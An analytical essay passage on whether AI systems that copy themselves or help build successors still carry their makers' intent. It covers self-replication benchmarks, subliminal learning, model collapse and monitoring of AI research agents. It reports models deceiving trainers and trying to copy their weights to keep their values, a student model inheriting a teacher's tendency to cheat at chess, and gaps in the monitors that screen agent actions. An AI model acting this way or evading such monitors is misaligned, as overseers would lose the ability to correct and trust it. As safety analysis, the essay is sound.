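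Perfect copying doesn't guarantee that the makers get what they wanted, either. Every perfect copy of the bath-mat robot would still head for white squares. Or suppose the best metal ore on the makers' home moon is bright, so they build mining machines that dig wherever the ground is brightest. On the dwarf planet Ceres, the brightest spots are probably a mixture of ice and salt. A perfect copy sent there would work exactly as designed, but it would collect that mixture instead of metal.

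A purpose can also change while the behaviour stays the same, at least if a machine's parts can get their functions from selection, as philosophers such as Ruth Millikan think hearts do. Suppose engineers give each machine a lamp so that salvage crews can find it at night. The crews eventually stop coming, but the lamp's heat also keeps the battery from freezing, so machines with working lamps leave more copies than those without. After enough generations, the lamp is for keeping the battery warm, though no human ever intended that. It shines as it always did, and every lamp descends from one that an engineer designed, but machines still have lamps because of the heat, not because of the engineers' intention.

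This example depends on the machines varying. Without variation, selection couldn't give the lamp a new function, and it would be natural to say that the lamp still had the function its designer gave it, even though it was no longer useful. The lamp's new function also doesn't give the machine a goal. Hearts have functions without wanting anything, and a machine could have many parts with new functions and still not care whether it froze.

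### Does it take evolution to have ends of one's own?

In Edge's *The Values Of Artificial Intelligence*, the writer S. Abbas Raza argues that only a fully Darwinian process can give a creature "purposive autonomy", or goals of its own. Our values, including the need to survive and reproduce, come from billions of years of evolution. If we program an AI, we choose what it wants. If we instead copy the structure of the human brain, the result will have a different body with different needs, and it would need a long period of reproduction, variation and selection to develop desires suited to them. Raza concludes that even robots built as weapons will only carry out their creators' intentions.

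In *Machines That Can Think Will Do More Good Than Harm*, the evolutionary biologist Mark Pagel (2015) similarly says that self-interest belongs to things that want to stay alive or, more accurately, to reproduce, and that computers don't mind if someone switches them off.

Raza says AI won't go through this kind of evolution "because we are not speaking of artificial life here". He therefore leaves out machines that copy themselves with small errors and compete for materials. If he is right about where goals come from, such machines could acquire their own goals, so his view counts against the claim that the thousandth copy must still carry human intent. He also thinks the process would take geological time, but that depends on how quickly the machines reproduce. A program that copied itself once a minute would go through more than 500,000 generations in a year. People, at 25 years per generation,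 would need about 13 million years to go through that many.

It is less clear that evolution is necessary. Raza assumes that a machine that hasn't evolved has the values its makers choose, but trained systems often end up with tendencies nobody chose, even if many of these are faults and not goals. As a different kind of counterexample, the computer scientist Daniel Hillis (2015) points out in *I Think, Therefore AI* that people have long been building ambitious, partly autonomous things such as governments and corporations. But these consist largely of people, who have evolved, so their ambition could come from their members.

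Evolution wouldn't necessarily make machines selfish, either. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that AI systems will undergo natural selection and that selection tends to produce selfishness. He relied on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some variants leave more descendants than others, and offspring resemble their parents. Boudry and Friederich reply that dogs meet all three conditions too. For many breeds, people bred the gentle, obedient dogs and killed the aggressive ones, which is nearly the opposite of selecting for selfishness.

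Boudry and Friederich think the most important factor is who controls reproduction. As long as people decide which systems to copy, the systems are domesticated, and their evolution could go on serving human purposes for a very long time. Domesticated systems can still be dangerous, since people breed fighting dogs and might select AI systems for skill at killing. But a fighting dog that attacks whomever its owner wants is still serving its owner's purpose, so it isn't a counterexample to the intent claim.

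If AI systems began to copy themselves without supervision, they would have gone feral, like cats that no longer live with people. Researchers have started to test this kind of copying with language-model agents. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that truly Darwinian competition among very intelligent feral machines would be a grave danger. But they add that such machines might direct their own evolution. The machines could choose which changes to make and which machines to copy, and they could borrow useful features from each other instead of inheriting everything from a parent. Omohundro and Bostrom would expect machines that already had their makers' goal to want to keep it, and such machines might use this control to make sure their copies had it too.

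### Would the machines' own needs win in the end?

Some writers on AI risk think that no amount of planning would work forever. They call their argument *substrate-needs convergence*, and it applies to machines that can learn and can make all their own parts:

1. Such machines need certain conditions to keep working, and these differ from the conditions that people need.
2. Everything the machines do affects their surroundings, and some of these effects help the machines or their parts to last longer or spread.
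3. Whatever has such effects becomes more common, whether or not anyone planned it.
4. No control system can detect and correct more than a small fraction of these effects.
5. So in the long run the machines will change the world to suit themselves, even if this kills us and whatever goals they started with.

For example, suppose some factories happen to release a gas that dries the air around them. Oxygen and moisture corrode metal, so their machines rust less and build more factories of the same kind. None of the machines needs to want dry air or wish anybody harm.

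In the same collection as Arikha, the psychologists Jessica Tracy and Kristin Laurin suggest a less bleak version. They imagine machines that control their own electricity and bandwidth and are responsible for their own survival. They expect the machines that last to be those that aim to increase their own efficiency or productivity, but they also think that machines able to cooperate would do best. Cooperation might lead the machines to develop selves and perhaps some empathy for us. But cooperating with other machines wouldn't necessarily make them kind to people, since ants cooperate well with each other and aren't kind to caterpillars.

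The convergence argument is right that selection can happen without anyone allowing it. Checking the code wouldn't be enough to prevent it, because selection can also act on differences in where the machines are, how worn their hardware is and what they have learned since they were built. Makers can't require machines that learn to stay identical to the first one, because learning changes them.

The argument's weak point is that it treats incomplete control as insufficient control. A thermostat keeps a room warm without tracking every molecule in it. Similarly, the machines, or people working with them, could measure the humidity and close the factories that were drying the air, without predicting every effect of every factory. Supporters answer that nobody may have thought to measure the harmful effects, and that a single unrestrained group of machines could outgrow all the restrained ones.

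The human body faces a similar problem. It contains trillions of cells, and any that divide faster than they should will leave more descendants than their neighbours. Cells repair their DNA, damaged cells often destroy themselves, and the immune system kills many of the rest. These defences usually keep cancer in check for decades without tracking everything that every cell does. They eventually fail in many people, and a civilization of machines would need defences that last far longer than a human life. But it could redesign its defences when they began to fail, which a body can't do.

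## What do AI systems pass on when they help to build other AI systems?

Nobody has built a machine that makes all its own parts, but AI systems can already have descendants in three ways. Anyone who has a model's weights can copy the model. Developers can train a new model to imitate an older one, using text the older one wrote. AI systems can also do some of the research that leads to a new model, such as writing its code or designing its training.

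### Exact copies

A file of weights is much easier to copy reliably than one of von Neumann's machines. A computer can compare the copy with the original and recopy the file if they differ, so copying errors needn't bring a line of models near Eigen's error threshold. An exact copy has all the dispositions of the original, including those its makers never intended.

But a copy of a model may not have the same instructions. Suppose an insurance company tells a model to discuss only insurance and never to promise a payout. That part of the company's intent is in a written instruction, not in the weights, so a copy running on somebody else's computer might promise a payout to anyone who asked, and the company couldn't correct it.

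An AI agent that copied itself without help would have to obtain its own weights, get money or computing power, set itself up on new computers, and stay there without people regaining control. *RepliBench* (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tests these skills separately. The institute tested seven models in a closed environment with simulated versions of many outside services, and none could do everything required. On 15 of the 20 kinds of task, the best model had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

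Allowing ten attempts is generous, since a model that succeeds only 7% of the time has about a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. But the scores may understate what some models could do, because models sometimes refused to finish a task after noticing that they were in a simulation, or skipped steps that seemed ethically dubious.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives later results for 11 of the 20 kinds of task. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The institute still thought they were unlikely to succeed in the real world, where an agent would have to complete all the steps in order without anyone noticing. An agent with a 60% chance of passing each of four independent stages would pass all four only about 13% of the time.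 Models were also worse at the later stages than the earlier ones. These results cover only models released up to October 2025, and newer ones may do considerably better.

The institute found no evidence that models had tried to copy themselves spontaneously, but it mentions research at Anthropic in which training rewarded models for behaviour that conflicted with their values. Some models deceived their trainers and tried to copy their weights elsewhere, apparently to preserve those values. The argument that rational agents protect their goals would predict this behaviour, though the experiments gave the models a reason for it.

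### A love of wolves, sent in numbers

Developers train models on other models' output partly because, as *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) notes, the supply of good human writing hasn't kept up with demand. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a model trained this way could pick up traits that the text never mentions, which they called *subliminal learning*.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) follows the same basic design:

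1. The researchers tell a model, the *teacher*, that it loves a certain animal. They then ask it for something unrelated, usually to continue a list of random numbers.
2. They throw out any answer that refers to the animal.
3. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the *student*, on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without showing it the instruction about the animal.
4. They ask the student 50 questions, such as what its favourite animal is.

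A student model trained on numbers that a teacher model generated often names the teacher's favorite animal more than it did before. Cloud and colleagues reported that a misaligned teacher could pass on its misalignment through numbers too.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with small models that anyone can download. One of them, Qwen, originally mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, it mentioned them in up to 50.4% of its answers with its default standing instruction, which identified it as Qwen. The figure reached 97.9% when the instruction identified it as ChatGPT during both training and questioning.

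Slight preferences for certain numbers seem to carry the trait. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes research that traced the effect to a few places in the lists, where teachers with different favorite animals would have chosen different digits. When the researchers left those places out of the training, most of the effect disappeared. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that in some very small models, the transfer got stronger as the teacher's choice of first number became less varied.

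Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain why a model that picks up a preference for certain numbers should also pick up a love of wolves. A tiny model with two weights, *a* and *b*, illustrates the idea. It answers a question about how much it likes wolves with *a*, and a question about numbers with *a* + *b*. The teacher and the student both start with *a* = 2 and *b* = 3. Training the teacher to like wolves more raises its *a* to 3, so it now answers the number question with 6, while the student still answers 5.

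Training the student to answer 6 raises both of its weights by the same amount, because both contribute equally to the answer:

a = 2.5, b = 3.5

The student now likes wolves more, although it was trained only on numbers. But a student that started with *a* = 2 and *b* = 5 would have answered the number question with 7, so training it to answer 6 would lower both weights and make it like wolves less.

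The theorem applies to much larger networks. Roughly, if the teacher and the student start with the same weights and the teacher then changes slightly, a small enough step of training on the teacher's outputs can't move the student's weights away from the teacher's and will usually move them closer, whatever the outputs are about. The theorem doesn't predict the size of the effect, and it covers only one small step, while real fine-tuning takes many.

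In most of the experiments the teacher only receives an instruction, so its weights don't change. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* cites a finding that explains how the instruction can still influence the student. The instruction affects the teacher much as if someone had added a fixed quantity to its internal activity, and the student learns to add something similar.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) explains the need for a shared starting point in a similar way to the tiny model. The teacher's odd numbers can pass its bias to a student only if the same internal connections link the numbers to the bias in both networks. Those connections are largely arbitrary, so a network with a different starting point probably won't have them.

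### How much could a student inherit?

Nief and colleagues doubt that this is a dependable way for traits to spread. Like many others, they fine-tune models with *LoRA*, a method that takes less computation because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. For a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, a typical addition might contain 16,000 adjustable numbers instead of a million. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was weak when the addition was very small or very large, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. A love of dolphins didn't transfer with an addition of any size, and the Llama 3.1 models showed no effect.

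The effect is therefore less likely to matter when a company trains all of a new model's weights. But some of Cloud and colleagues' most reliable results came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI doesn't publish how the service works, so nobody outside the company can say whether the same limit applies there.

The student's instructions also affected how often it mentioned wolves. The student that mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers had the default instruction during both training and questioning. With the same weights, it mentioned wolves in 19.9% of its answers when the researchers told it during questioning that it was ChatGPT, and in 12.9% when they gave it no instruction. An exact copy of a model could therefore have a trait that hardly shows under some instructions, and a company that tested it only under those instructions might miss the trait.

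It is also unclear whether the student acquires a preference. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* points out that when a teacher prefers owls, the concept of owls is also active in it, so a student that says "owl" more often may have picked up only the concept.

*Beyond Owls* (2026) is more informative about this, because it tests behaviour that goes beyond saying a certain word. In one experiment, the teacher tended to cheat at a computer chess game, and students trained on 100,000 of its number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of their games. But these students were also given the probabilities the teacher assigned to its 32 most likely choices at each point, which reveal much more than the choice it made. In another experiment, students learned to switch to French after a female name. Training on the numbers alone could also produce this, but it took 4.5 million sequences.

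*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that a student model sometimes becomes more likely to show a trait related to its teacher's instead of the same trait. If the teacher's favourite colour is emerald, for example, the student might come to favour another shade of green.

The researchers gave their teachers these traits on purpose, so the experiments don't show a trait arising by accident. But the method doesn't depend on anyone knowing about the trait. If a developer's older model had an unnoticed tendency to cheat, a student could inherit it, and searching the training data for references to cheating wouldn't reveal it.

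### What gets lost

Training on a model's output can also lose information. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described how, when each new model learns from text written by the one before, the models gradually lose information about the original human data, starting with whatever is rare. Researchers call this *model collapse*.

Suppose a model's makers have trained it to warn people about an unusual drug interaction, and the warning appears in one of every 10,000 answers. If a student learns from 5,000 of those answers, there is about a 61% chance that none of them contains the warning:

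(1 − 1/10,000)^5,000 ≈ 0.61

Unless the student learns about the interaction from another source, it won't give the warning, and neither will any model trained only on its answers. In von Neumann's machines, a copying error changes the description, but here the warning disappears even if every answer is copied perfectly, because it wasn't in the sample. A love of wolves is much less likely to disappear this way if it slightly affects thousands of answers. Repeated training could therefore preserve a widespread quirk and lose a rare precaution that the makers cared about.

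According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), model collapse is inevitable if models train only on data that other models generated. Researchers disagree about how much it helps to mix in human data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse did not occur when developers kept the original data and added each generation's output to it. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites later work arguing that this only delays collapse, and that each generation may need fresh human data.

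Part of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* mainly addresses errors that grow without limit, which keeping the human data can prevent. But errors can stop growing and still be larger than they would have been. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on the accumulated mixture tends to do worse than one trained only on real data.

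Developers don't have to train on everything a model writes, either. They can discard bad answers and add more examples of rare cases, so the people who wanted the drug warning could make sure it was there, as long as they remembered that they wanted it.

### Who decides what the next model should be?

AI systems that do research can influence a new model even if it never trains on anything they wrote. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published measurements of how much of this work their systems do. The figures are self-reported, and the companies measured different things.

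Anthropic measured Claude's role in its AI research and development on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full automation. As Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains, Claude "leads" a piece of work if it can do most of it from a general request while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It either led or collaborated closely with people on more than 90% of the work. None of the work was fully automated, which would require Claude to identify a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution without anyone's involvement.

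Claude itself rated much of this. According to Globaia, a website that charts the company's figures, the company divided the work into 378 kinds of task and compared Claude's ratings with those of its staff. They agreed exactly 59% of the time and were within one level of each other 97% of the time. Two staff members rating the same task agreed exactly only 35% of the time. Claude's ratings therefore look reasonable, but the levels seem hard for anyone to apply, so the 26% is less precise than it sounds.

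OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its agents were running for 3.1 working days for every working day of human labour, though this figure doesn't measure how much they achieved. People had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

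METR, an outside organization, spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's research and published its findings in November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's conclusion that the company made about two years' progress in one year, and that most of the speed-up was due to AI. Staff who used the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, which is hard to reconcile with only a doubling in the pace of progress unless other parts of the work were holding them back.

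METR thinks AI speeds up the research mainly by assisting people and can't yet make the most important contributions alone. The public can't fully check this because Anthropic removed much of the evidence from the published version. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, as saying the evidence was commercially sensitive and could have helped others go faster.

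As far as outsiders can tell, people still set the main aims at both companies. OpenAI says that people choose its research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Epoch AI's map of the work at leading companies similarly shows AI already leading much of the coding while people choose what to work on and what to release.

This is good evidence that humans set the overall direction, but doing so leaves many smaller choices open. Suppose a researcher asks Claude to make the next model better at explaining blood tests. Claude writes thousands of example explanations, decides which count as clear, and reports that the new model has improved. If Claude tends to sound more certain than the evidence allows, its examples will too. The new model may then learn to explain blood tests clearly and to exaggerate what they show. This can happen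 even if the two models have different starting points, because the false certainty is in the text.

The researcher might catch the problem if she read enough of the examples, but people can read only a small part of what these systems produce. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at any one time in August. One monitor screens every action before it happens and blocked about one in 47,000, but Globaia says it is meant to stop fast, irreversible harm, such as an agent copying a model's weights. A second monitor looks for slower problems and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. About 50 of those reach a person, and they probably wouldn't include one flagged for an overconfident sentence about cholesterol.

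The new model would have learned both the clarity and the exaggeration from the same examples. A defender of the intent claim could say that the model still carries human intent, because a person wanted it to explain blood tests clearly. That is true only of the clarity, since nobody wanted the exaggeration.
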